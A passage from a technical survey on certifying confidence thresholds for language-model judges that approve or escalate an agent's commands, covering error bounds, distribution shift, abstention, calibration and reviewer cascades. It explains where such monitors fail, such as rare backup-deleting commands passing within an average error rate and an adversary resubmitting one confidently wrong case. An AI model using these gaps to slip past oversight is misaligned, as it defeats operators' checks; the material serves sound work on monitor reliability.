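Each test can use the full 5% because the order is fixed. To certify any threshold whose true error rate is above the target, the procedure has to pass the first such threshold on the list by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. A sequence that starts at a threshold accepting fewer than 149 calibration cases stops at once and certifies nothing, because the bound can't get below 2% even with no errors.

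The guarantee worked well on images. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and set a target error rate of 1% with δ = 0.001. The certified threshold accepted 78.6% of the test pictures, and the network was wrong on 0.92% of those. On the harder ImageNet dataset, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% while accepting almost 60% of the test pictures, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

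*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the bound to a judge with two thresholds. The judge first checks an answer from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty exceeds the first threshold, it searches the web and judges the answer again, and if its uncertainty then exceeds the second, it abstains. The same binomial bound holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, because the case and the thresholds determine whether the system accepts. But the method searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most cases, and the proof doesn't cover a pair chosen this way. The paper also reports a version that divides δ by the number of pairs. With 1,000 candidate values for each threshold, there are a million pairs, and the bound for 300 cases without an error rises to 5.4%.

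Certification can also greatly reduce coverage. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for model reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The detector abstained on 51% of cases to keep its guarantee, which is only asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the number of calibration cases grows without limit.

### What the average leaves out

The 95% confidence level refers to the random draw of the calibration set. If many operators each drew a fresh set and followed the procedure, at most one in twenty would end up with a threshold that misses the target. The bound no longer applies if an operator keeps adjusting the judge's prompt until the same calibration set gives a good result.

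The bound also applies to errors measured against the calibration labels, even if those labels are wrong. In one of their labelling methods, Badshah and colleagues had a small language model compare each answer with a reference answer. If an operator takes labels from the reviewer, any error that the weak model and the reviewer both make counts as a correct verdict.

A more serious limitation for oversight is that the target is an average error rate over accepted cases. Suppose that one in 1,000 accepted commands deletes a backup, and that the judge confidently passes all of them. If it is right about everything else, its error rate on accepted cases is 0.1%, within a 1% target. The guarantee therefore holds even though the system lets through every command of the kind the operator most wants to stop. The calibration set may not reveal the problem, since 300 accepted cases have a 74% chance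 of containing no such command.

Weighting errors by severity helps only a little. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition of risk allows any bounded loss, so a deleted backup could count for more than a needless delay. But the exact binomial bound applies only when each judgement is scored as right or wrong, so the operator would need a different and usually looser bound. A heavy weight also has no effect on the measured loss if that kind of case never appears in the calibration set.

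Raising the threshold can make the accepted verdicts on one kind of case less accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested five datasets in which models rely on a misleading cue. In chest X-rays, for example, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lung by looking for the tube that doctors use to drain it. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still be untreated. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model abstained more. Accuracy on the worst group rose slowly on one dataset, both rose and fell on three, and fell on the fifth, which involved recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities.

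Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the confidence with a plus sign if the verdict is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Confidence here starts at 0 for a coin toss and has no upper limit. A threshold of τ accepts correct verdicts with margins above τ and errors with margins below −τ. If a group's margins are symmetric around their mean and meet a technical condition that bell curves satisfy, its accuracy rises with the threshold when it starts at 50% or more, and falls when it starts lower. For example, if the margins follow a bell curve with mean −0.25 and standard deviation 1, raising the threshold removes a larger share of the correct verdicts than of the errors. The judge is right on 40% of these cases with no threshold, on 32% of those it accepts at a threshold of 1, and on 23% at a threshold of 2.

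Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained the models to minimise the loss on the worst group, the groups became similar in accuracy and abstention helped all of them. This method requires group labels during training.

An operator can also certify a separate threshold for each kind of case. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) arranged questions in a tree by subject and difficulty and computed a bound for each branch, dividing δ among the branches. On the science questions of the ARC Challenge benchmark, two of their three models stayed within a 10% error limit in every group, whereas a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. However, the method reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points, and on a harder benchmark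 some models abstained on every question. The method also tries 100 thresholds in each group and picks the loosest one that passes, without correcting for the number of tries, so the exact bound doesn't fully cover that choice.

Separate bounds work only for kinds of case that the operator has thought of and can find enough examples of. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% on commands that delete backups requires 299 accepted examples with no errors. If such commands make up one in 1,000 accepted commands, a random sample would need about 300,000 accepted commands to include that many. Deliberately writing or collecting examples takes less work, but the bound is then valid only if they resemble the real ones.

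Refining the groups never leads to a guarantee for every individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) discusses this for methods that predict a range for a number. Earlier proofs showed that if a method keeps its promised accuracy at every input, whatever the distribution, its ranges must have infinite expected length when the inputs vary continuously. For a judge, the equivalent would be to escalate every case. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes the same limit and reviews later attempts to achieve part of the guarantee.

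### Reweighting when the mix of cases changes

The binomial proof assumes that calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same source. Three hundred commands from three long sessions aren't independent, because commands within a session resemble each other and one misunderstanding can produce dozens of errors. The proof also fails if the source changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work in which such guarantees failed under distribution shift unless they were verified again on new data.

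If only the mix of cases changes, the operator can correct for it by weighting the calibration cases. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in the calibration set and Q(x) its probability in use. The *density ratio* w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times as common the case is in use as in the calibration set. Weighting each calibration case by w(x) gives the calibration set the same mix as the cases in use, since P(x) × w(x) = Q(x). The operator then estimates the accepted-error rate in use by dividing the total weight of the accepted errors by the total weight of all accepted cases.

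For example, suppose 1,000 accepted calibration cases include 900 routine commands with 9 errors and 100 database commands with 10 errors. The overall error rate is 1.9%. In use, half of the accepted commands involve databases. Each routine case therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each database case a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted errors are 9 × 0.56 + 10 × 5 = 55, out of a total weight of 1,000, so the corrected error rate is 5.5%.

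*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on recalibrating model judges, gives two conditions for this correction. The right answer for a given input must stay the same, and the calibration set must cover every kind of case that occurs in use. A new security policy that forbids previously acceptable commands would break the first condition, and a tool first used after the operator collected the calibration set would break the second. Cases involving that tool have a P(x) of zero, which makes the ratio infinite and leaves no old cases to reweight.

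Rare cases are a problem well before that point. In the example, the result depends mostly on the 100 database commands, so a few more or fewer errors among them would change it a lot. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound for reweighted data, and the bound's main error term grows in proportion to the largest ratio. If a kind of case becomes 50 times as common, the operator therefore needs a much larger calibration set. The operator also has to estimate the ratios, which is easy with two labelled kinds of command but much harder with free text, where almost every input is new in some respect.

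### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A classifier that must answer every case can't have a useful guarantee when old and new cases don't overlap. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from known impossibility results that a guarantee requires either assuming some structure in the shift or allowing abstention. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved what abstention can achieve when the new cases may come from any distribution, or even from an adversary who knows the classifier.

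An ordinary confidence threshold fails against such an adversary, who only has to find one confident error and submit it repeatedly. Each copy looks normal on its own, so the attack can be detected only by looking at many similar cases together. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the method a batch of new, unlabelled cases before it rejects any.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h that makes no errors on the labelled cases. It then searches for an alternative classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the labelled cases but disagrees with it on many new ones. It rejects every new case where the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest until no alternative disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the new cases.

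The proof is short if the true labelling rule belongs to the type of classifier being considered. The true rule agrees with h on all the old cases, because h made no errors on them. If the system accepted wrong labels from h on more than a share ε of the new cases, the true rule would be an alternative that disagrees with h too often, so the search would have continued. Every alternative agrees with h on the old cases, so the algorithm rejects none of them and few future cases like them.

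Here "error" means the share of all new cases that the system accepts and gets wrong. If it rejects 90% of new cases and errs on 1% of the total, its error rate on accepted cases is 10%. The theory also can't guarantee a low rejection rate on new cases. That rate is at most the rejection rate on the old distribution plus the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. If 30% of new cases are of a kind never seen before and the rest are unchanged, the system may reject that 30% and a little more. If all of them are of a new kind, it may reject everything.

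The theorem also requires impractically large samples. Their size depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. Even for d = 10, roughly the flexibility of a linear classifier with nine inputs, 100,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled cases guarantee only that errors stay below 20% and rejections of familiar cases below 10%. Lowering these limits to 2% and 1% takes about 14 million cases of each kind. These are worst-case figures, and the method can do much better in practice. In an experiment with handwritten letters, an adversary took one misread image of each letter and repeated it thousands of times with invisible changes. A standard selective network rejected 24% of the cases and had an error rate of 77%. A simple version of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which trains a second classifier to tell new cases from old and rejects those it classifies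 as new, kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low.

The guarantee weakens if no available rule is perfect. When the best rule is wrong on a fraction η of cases, no method can guarantee that the error rate on new cases and the rejection rate on familiar ones will both stay below √(η/8). With η = 2%, this floor is 5%. For a model judge that assesses open-ended work, η may well be higher.

Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) reduced the computation the method needs. Their algorithm splits cases by the classifier's verdict, so a monitor would handle "safe" and "dangerous" commands separately. Within each group, it trains classifiers to recognise new cases while almost never mistaking an old case for a new one, and it rejects the cases they recognise as new. This requires a learning method that only has to cope with noise in one direction, which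 is easier than the general problem Rejectron has to solve. They also showed that a weaker learning method would not be enough. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete efficient algorithms for some simple types of classifier, such as straight-line separators.

Nobody knows whether the right verdicts on an agent's commands belong to any such simple type, so these theorems don't certify a language-model judge. They do suggest supplementing the confidence threshold by comparing batches of recent cases with the calibration set and escalating those that are clearly new. A monitor that must decide before each command runs can't wait for a batch, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that rejection can still be useful afterwards, for example in a daily check that flags past decisions for inspection.

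### How far a real judge is from a perfect selector

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score can leave most cases to the reviewer. Judge B from the first table reports 0.90 confidence on every case and is wrong on 10% of them. It can't meet a 5% error target at any threshold, so the procedure escalates every case. For Judge A, a calibration set of 1,000 cases might give 750 accepted verdicts with 20 errors. The bound on the error rate is then 3.9%, which is below the target, so the system can accept three-quarters of the cases.

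Rabanser and Papernot measure the shortfall against a perfect selector that accepts all the right verdicts before any wrong one. If the judge is right on a share a of all cases, the perfect selector has no errors up to coverage a. Beyond that it has to accept wrong verdicts, and its accuracy at coverage c is a/c. At 75% coverage, Judge A's accepted verdicts are 97.3% accurate where a perfect selector would reach 100%, a gap of 2.7 points. At 95% coverage Judge A reaches 91.2% and the perfect selector 94.7%. Rabanser and Papernot proved an upper bound on this gap with five parts:

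| Part of the gap | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input doesn't determine the right answer, or labels are unreliable | Repeated or cleaner labels, if labelling is the cause |
| Model limits | The judge is too weak to learn the best available rule | A stronger judge |
| Ranking error | Confidence puts wrong verdicts above right ones | Scores that use more information, or several independent models |
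| Sampling error | The calibration or test set is finite | More labelled cases; four times as many halve it |
| Training and shift | Training stopped short of the best fit, or the cases changed | Better training, adaptation to the new cases |

The parts are better read as a list of causes than as amounts that add up to the gap, because one change can affect several of them. A stronger judge, for example, often ranks its errors better too. The formal term for model limits is also very loose, since by definition it can be large even for a perfect classifier on cases where the right answer is "no".

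Order-preserving recalibration doesn't reduce the gap, because it leaves the accepted set unchanged. It doesn't reduce the part due to model limits either, although Rabanser and Papernot say it does, because the term they define depends only on the verdicts and the accepted cases. Some recalibration methods do harm. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores within a range with a single value, so the system has to choose at random among cases it could previously rank.

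A different remedy is to choose a new threshold on fresh labelled cases. This can restore a valid bound after a shift, and a larger calibration set reduces the sampling error. But if the shift has made the judge confidently wrong, the new threshold can restore the bound only by escalating more cases.

If every command is either destructive or harmless, Judge A's 2.7-point gap is entirely ranking error, with no contribution from noise. A perfect ranking would put the judge's 200 confident errors below its correct verdicts, but information that separates them is hard to find in practice. Rabanser and Papernot suggest testing whether such information exists by training a second model to predict, from the input and the judge's internal state, whether the judge is right. If the second model predicts errors better than the judge's own confidence does, the ranking can improve. If it doesn't, there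 may still be errors that neither the confidence nor the second model can detect.

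## Measurements of whether confidence marks a judge's errors

Confidence marks errors much better for some judges and tasks than for others. In the best cases, a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one about nine times in ten. In other cases, confidence does no better than chance, and with some models it is higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Part of the variation comes from how the operator obtains a confidence score from the model.

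### Ways to get a confidence from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the verdict is a single token, such as A or B, the operator can use its probability as the confidence. With raw scores l(A) and l(B) for the two labels,

p(A) = e^l(A) / (e^l(A) + e^l(B)),

and the confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). This costs nothing extra, but it only measures how firmly the model is set on writing that label at that point. A judge that has just written three paragraphs in favour of A will almost certainly write A next, however weak the argument was.

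*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that label probabilities cluster above 0.999 when a judge must give its verdict in a structured data format. On three Qwen3.5 models, the error ranking was between 0.32 and 0.49. These judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so escalating their least confident verdicts would probably catch fewer errors than escalating at random. On the same models, a score computed from the judge's written reasoning (for example, whether its individual checks support its final verdict) reached 0.56 to 0.70. Many operators can't see label probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro.

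The operator can instead ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, and the number can reflect doubts that the judge raised in its reasoning. But the number is generated text, and models have tended to state high, round values. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on 490 pairs of answers. Stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency by 0.12 on average across bands of confidence, and label probabilities differed by 0.27. Where the judge's label probability for answer A averaged 0.03, A was the better answer 31% of the time.

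The wording of the request for confidence also matters. Hsiao added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both verdicts before deciding. On fact-checking tasks, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models became less accurate with the longer prompt, while newer ones lost little accuracy. On recent GPT models, confidence stated this way also agreed with experts' ratings of summaries more consistently than scores from token probabilities, especially on subjective criteria. But agreement with quality ratings doesn't measure how well a score identifies wrong verdicts, so this result doesn't show which is better for deciding when to escalate.

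A third method, which Jain and colleagues used for their fact-checker, measures confidence as the share of repeated runs that agree. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one. The share measures how stable the verdict is, so a mistake the judge makes every time gets a confidence of 1. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that models had answered wrongly with high confidence and asked each one ten more times. In 68.4% of cases, the models kept giving the same false answer.

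If we have access to a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute), we can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from them whether the verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the activations at the judge's last token to minimise the Brier score. This score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the predicted confidence and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If a verdict is right with probability p, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This is lowest when c = p, so the probe gets its best expected score by predicting the true probability.

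They compared the methods on three sets of paired answers. These are the average calibration errors, in percentage points, with Llama 70B as the judge:

| Source of confidence | PPE Correctness (used to train the probe) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 13.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 20.2 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| Probe | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The probe was worse on RewardBench, where the comparisons are easier. The judge was right so often there that its high stated confidence was close to its actual accuracy, while the probe's confidence estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues also found that fewer verdicts had high probe confidence than high stated confidence, but those verdicts were more accurate. The table covers only calibration, so it can't show which method is better for choosing cases to escalate.

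### Overconfidence on hard comparisons

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. With stated confidence, the calibration error was 12 points for the best models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. It was 26 points for GPT-4.1, 39 for GPT-4o and 74 for Mistral Nemo. GPT-4o's error rose to 45 points with label probabilities and 47 with agreement among ten runs.

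They also devised a score for the verdicts an operator would act on, those with confidence within 10 points of either end of the scale. The score is (e^(a − 0.5) − 1) × s, where a is the fraction of those verdicts that were right and s is the percentage of all verdicts they make up. GPT-4o scored 1.57. Its verdicts clustered above 90% confidence, and if at least half of them were in the scored range, the formula implies that at most 53% of those were right. GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Nemo had negative scores, so fewer than half of their verdicts in that range were right.

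These results probably exaggerate the problem. Random guessing between two answers would give 50% accuracy, but Mistral Nemo's accuracy was 20%. Either it chose the worse answer 80% of the time, or the scoring also counted something else as an error, such as a tie or a missing verdict. Li and colleagues, who also used 350 JudgeBench pairs, measured accuracies more than 8 points higher for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each verdict wrongly marked as an error widens the measured gap between confidence and accuracy. Still, a few points of accuracy can't explain a gap as large as GPT-4o's.

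### Error ranking in JEV and GPT-6

Li and colleagues measured error ranking as well as calibration, and included much newer models. They compared JEV with 14 generative language models and two reward models. The generative models received the same instructions as JEV and had to return a verdict and a probability for every allowed label, with no explanation. They state these probabilities as text, while JEV produces them directly. The main test sets were 1,500 pairs from RewardBench (which covers chat, safety and reasoning), 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and 3,000 answers from HaluEval, where the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

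JEV's confidence was a useful guide on these tasks. It was right on 55.1% of the 214 cases where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 97.8% of the 2,332 cases where its confidence was 1. The error rankings for single judgments were:

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.827 |
| GPT-6 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.831 |

On JudgeBench, when one of JEV's errors is compared with one of its correct verdicts, the error has the higher confidence about a quarter of the time. About 51 errors (2.2% of 2,332) had a confidence of exactly 1, so no usable threshold would escalate them.

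On another task, JEV's error ranking fell to 0.498, no better than chance. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 checked 200 general chatbot responses for false statements without a reference text. They agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of cases, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. The ranking also got worse, though less severely, when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one.

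JEV did less well at marking work against a rubric, a list of criteria with levels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested it on seven sets of material that people had rated on ordered scales, including chatbot replies and essays by language learners. Its error ranking was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six sets and 0.49 on the essays. For Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same kind, it was between 0.60 and 0.78 on the same six sets and 0.52 on the essays.

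Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. On the sets with several human raters, Rao and Callison-Burch examined 72 of JEV's most confident errors, and in 62 of them the raters had disagreed with each other. (On the most confident errors across all seven sets, 96% of the verdicts from three other model judges repeated JEV's answer.)

### When a stronger judge is confidently wrong

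The results of Li and colleagues on the two sets of paired answers cast doubt on whether a more capable judge is better at recognising its own mistakes. The table shows how many errors each judge made and how many of those had a confidence of 0.9 or more. Some counts come from rounded percentages and may be off by one or two.

| Judge | RewardBench errors | With confidence 0.9 or more | JudgeBench errors | With confidence 0.9 or more |
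|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 113 | 24 (21%) | 75 | 9 (12%) |
| GPT-6 | 113 | 46 (41%) | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86 | 45 (53%) | 44 | 30 (68%) |

On RewardBench, JEV and GPT-6 were equally accurate, but GPT-6 made almost twice as many errors with confidence of 0.9 or above. On JudgeBench, a larger share of GPT-6's errors were that confident, but it was still the safer judge at this threshold because it made so few errors in total. Only 2.0% of its verdicts at 0.9 or above were wrong, compared with 6.5% of JEV's.

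Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the risk more clearly. It made 44 errors on JudgeBench where JEV made 75, so an operator might reasonably replace JEV with Gemini. But if the threshold stayed at 0.9, about 30 wrong verdicts would go unreviewed instead of 9. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because JEV escalates 61% of the pairs at that threshold and so requires far more reviews. A higher threshold might suit Gemini better. In any case, the operator has to choose the threshold again whenever the judge changes, because a threshold chosen for one judge has no fixed meaning for another.

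Part of Gemini's problem came from asking it only once. When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, 52% of the verdicts that Gemini changed had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 3 of the 95 that JEV changed. Averaging the probabilities from both orders raised Gemini's error-ranking score from 0.817 to 0.905, while JEV's barely changed, from 0.863 to 0.858. The order of the answers had apparently made Gemini overconfident, and asking again with the order swapped could reveal this. The generative models also ran at low effort and gave no explanations, so they had little opportunity to reason and might rank their errors differently in another setup.

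Wrong labels explain some of the rest. As a judge improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but its correct verdicts still count as errors wherever the benchmark's label is wrong, and its confidence in them is often justified. On HaluEval, GPT-6 made 296 apparent errors with confidence of 0.9 or above, and JEV made 171. A member of the team rechecked the disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. After the corrections, only 4 of GPT-6's 32 errors in that sample remained, and 10 of JEV's 30. If GPT-6's confident errors resemble that sample, most of those verdicts were correct. Wrong labels don't explain the confident errors on JudgeBench, where human checking mostly supported the labels.

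There may also be a selection effect. The errors that a better judge avoids are likely to be ones where a weaker judge was unsure. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be cases where a wrong answer looks convincing. The share of confident errors would therefore rise even if their number did not, and the review stage would become less useful as the first judge improved.

### How post-training changes confidence

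Another likely cause is *post-training*, in which developers further train a text-predicting base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The base models each gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more, while the post-trained versions each gave 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

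The increase is partly because the post-trained models were confident more often. They gave 24% to 40% of their answers with confidence of 0.95 or above, compared with 6% to 13% for the base models. But the published counts also imply that the error rate among these answers, which an operator using a 0.95 threshold would accept, rose from 3–4% for the base models to between 11% and 26% for the post-trained models.

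Repeated sampling did no better. Huang and colleagues measured how much a model's sampled answers differed in meaning and used this to tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure scored 0.78 at ranking errors for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. To check whether the chat format was responsible, they also tested models without it. Three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so changes to the models themselves caused most of the effect on Mistral-7B and a smaller part of it on the other two. The models were answering questions, and a judge's confidence in a verdict may behave differently.

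They propose that this happens because preference training keeps rewarding a wider gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, even when the model has no knowledge to support the preference. They tested a version that limits this gap when the model is uncertain. On Mistral-7B, it led to up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard preference training, with about the same performance on general reasoning tests.

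Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that all the models tested on mathematics had calibration errors above 30 points before this training and were even more overconfident after it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the effect depends on when one measures confidence. After training on feedback from a teacher model, confidence was inversely related to accuracy during a late stretch of reasoning.

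Benchmark scoring encourages overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores better than one that abstains. The paper also cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes this as a basic mechanism behind their miscalibration and proposes a way to reduce it without retraining. A judge that states confidence in its own verdict is also rating its own output, so its confidence may be inflated in the same way.

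Further training can also restore calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained copies of one small Qwen3 model on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates correct examples, brought its confidence back into line with its accuracy. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the model more accurate, but it did not correct the confidence. One could also reward a model directly for reporting its confidence honestly, for instance with the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards for this purpose. Such a reward removes the incentive to overstate confidence, but the model can still report only the doubts it has some basis for.

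### What recalibration can and cannot do

Most operators can't retrain the judge, so they adjust its confidence scores afterwards. With two labels, temperature scaling at a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.90 into 0.75. The cases keep their order, and a wrong verdict tied with a right one at 0.99 stays tied with it at 0.91. No formula based only on the old confidence can break such a tie.

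Such a formula can still make the scale easier to use. In *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, Zellinger and Thomson (2024) replaced each probability p with log(1/(1 − p)), which spreads out values bunched near 1. For example, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict how often answers with each value were right. With only 50 or 100 labelled examples, the transformation halved the calibration error compared with the same regression on untransformed probabilities.

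Corrections may also fail to carry over to other tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* observes that earlier research on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Li and colleagues found that JEV needed quite different corrections on different benchmarks. The best temperature on a small set of examples was 0.65 for RewardBench, which makes JEV more confident, but 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval, which make it less confident. Even with a separate temperature for each benchmark, JEV's probabilities got worse on new RewardBench and JudgeBench cases by a standard measure, and improved only on HaluEval.

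Calibration by group can do more because it uses information besides the score. Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers and gives 1,000 verdicts a confidence of 0.90. It is right on 900 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. The judge preferred the longer answer in half of the cases and was right on 82% of those. It preferred the shorter answer in the other half and was right on 98%. Calibrating the groups separately changes their confidence to 0.82 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 now escalates the 500 cases in the first group, which contain 90 of the 100 errors. The other ten errors have the same confidence of 0.98 as 490 correct verdicts, so no threshold can separate them.

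*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats known biases of model judges as this kind of miscalibration. The groups can depend on which answer came first, which was longer, or whether one came from the judge's own model family. The method corrects many overlapping groups at once, using a numerical representation of the text. It can also correct a bias that nobody has named if the representation contains enough information about the pattern of errors, though the guarantee is stronger for named biases.

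The correction can also change verdicts. If the judge gives the first answer a 55% chance of being better and the correction for its group lowers that to 45%, the verdict switches to the second answer. The paper proves that accuracy improves when the new confidence in these cases is far enough from 50% to outweigh the remaining calibration error. On five benchmarks, the method reduced bias and improved the judges' predictions.

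### Predicting errors from several signals

One can also train a separate model to predict the judge's errors. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Performance Predictors* for content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a rule. Their predictor combined the label probabilities with the model's stated confidence. It also used two extra answers the model could give, one for missing evidence and one for a rule that didn't clearly cover the case. When a model chose one of these, the researchers asked it again for a yes or no and kept the first answer as a warning sign.

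They tested seven models on a set of English texts and nine on short videos in 12 languages. For comparison, they ranked errors by the label probabilities alone, in three ways. The table gives the best of these three and the trained predictor for some of the models:

| Model | Texts: label probabilities | Texts: predictor | Videos: label probabilities | Videos: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
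| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

On the texts, the predictor ranked errors better for all seven models, though the difference for GPT-4o was negligible. For GPT-4o mini, the gain was large enough to make escalation worthwhile. Accepting everything without review would have cost an estimated $127 in errors. The best threshold on label probabilities escalated 331 cases and cost $132, while the predictor escalated 148 and cost $38. These estimates assume that human reviewers are always right and that a review costs 64% as much as an error.

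On the videos, the predictor ranked errors better for only three of the nine models. Each video test set contained just 45 errors, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, and the predictor had fewer examples to learn from than with the texts. Bachar and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, hoping to get further signals from the reasoning. They left this out of the reported results because it made the models more confident and worse calibrated.

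## Experiments with a stronger model as reviewer

Escalating only the uncertain cases to a stronger model can save much of that model's cost with little or no loss of accuracy. The combined system is rarely more accurate than the best single model, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers often test a cascade by comparing it with the reviewer working alone on the same labelled cases. Both give the same verdict on every escalated case, so any difference comes from the accepted ones:

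cascade's accuracy − reviewer's accuracy = (1 − e) × (judge's accuracy on accepted cases − reviewer's accuracy on the same cases),

where e is the escalation rate. A cascade can therefore beat its reviewer only if the weak judge is more accurate than the reviewer on the cases where it is confident.

### An early cascade with a 90% target

In 2024, Jung and colleagues built a cascade from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all now obsolete. The models had to pick which of two summaries most human annotators preferred. If GPT-4 Turbo, the last model in the cascade, was also unsure, the system gave no verdict.

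To get their confidence signal, *simulated annotators*, they prompted each judge five times. Each prompt contained five example comparisons with one particular annotator's choices, to make the judge answer roughly as that person would. The confidence was the average probability of the winning summary over the five prompts. If summary A got probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the judge chose A with a confidence of 0.7.

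To see how much the annotators' choices contributed, Jung and colleagues also tried examples with random choices. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on the summaries:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error (points) | Error ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 19.6 | 0.731 |
| Stated number | 19.4 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random choices | 7.9 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, real annotators' choices | 3.9 | 0.755 |

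Random choices removed most of the overconfidence, so much of the improvement in calibration apparently came from averaging over varied prompts. Random choices barely changed the error ranking, and the real choices improved it only a little. On a set of chatbot answers, random choices helped more, raising the ranking score from 0.642 to 0.705, while real choices raised it to 0.723.

Jung and colleagues aimed for at least 90% of the accepted verdicts to match the human majority. They chose the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing on 500 labelled pairs and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

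| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accepted at a confidence of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cascade, accepted at a confidence of 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

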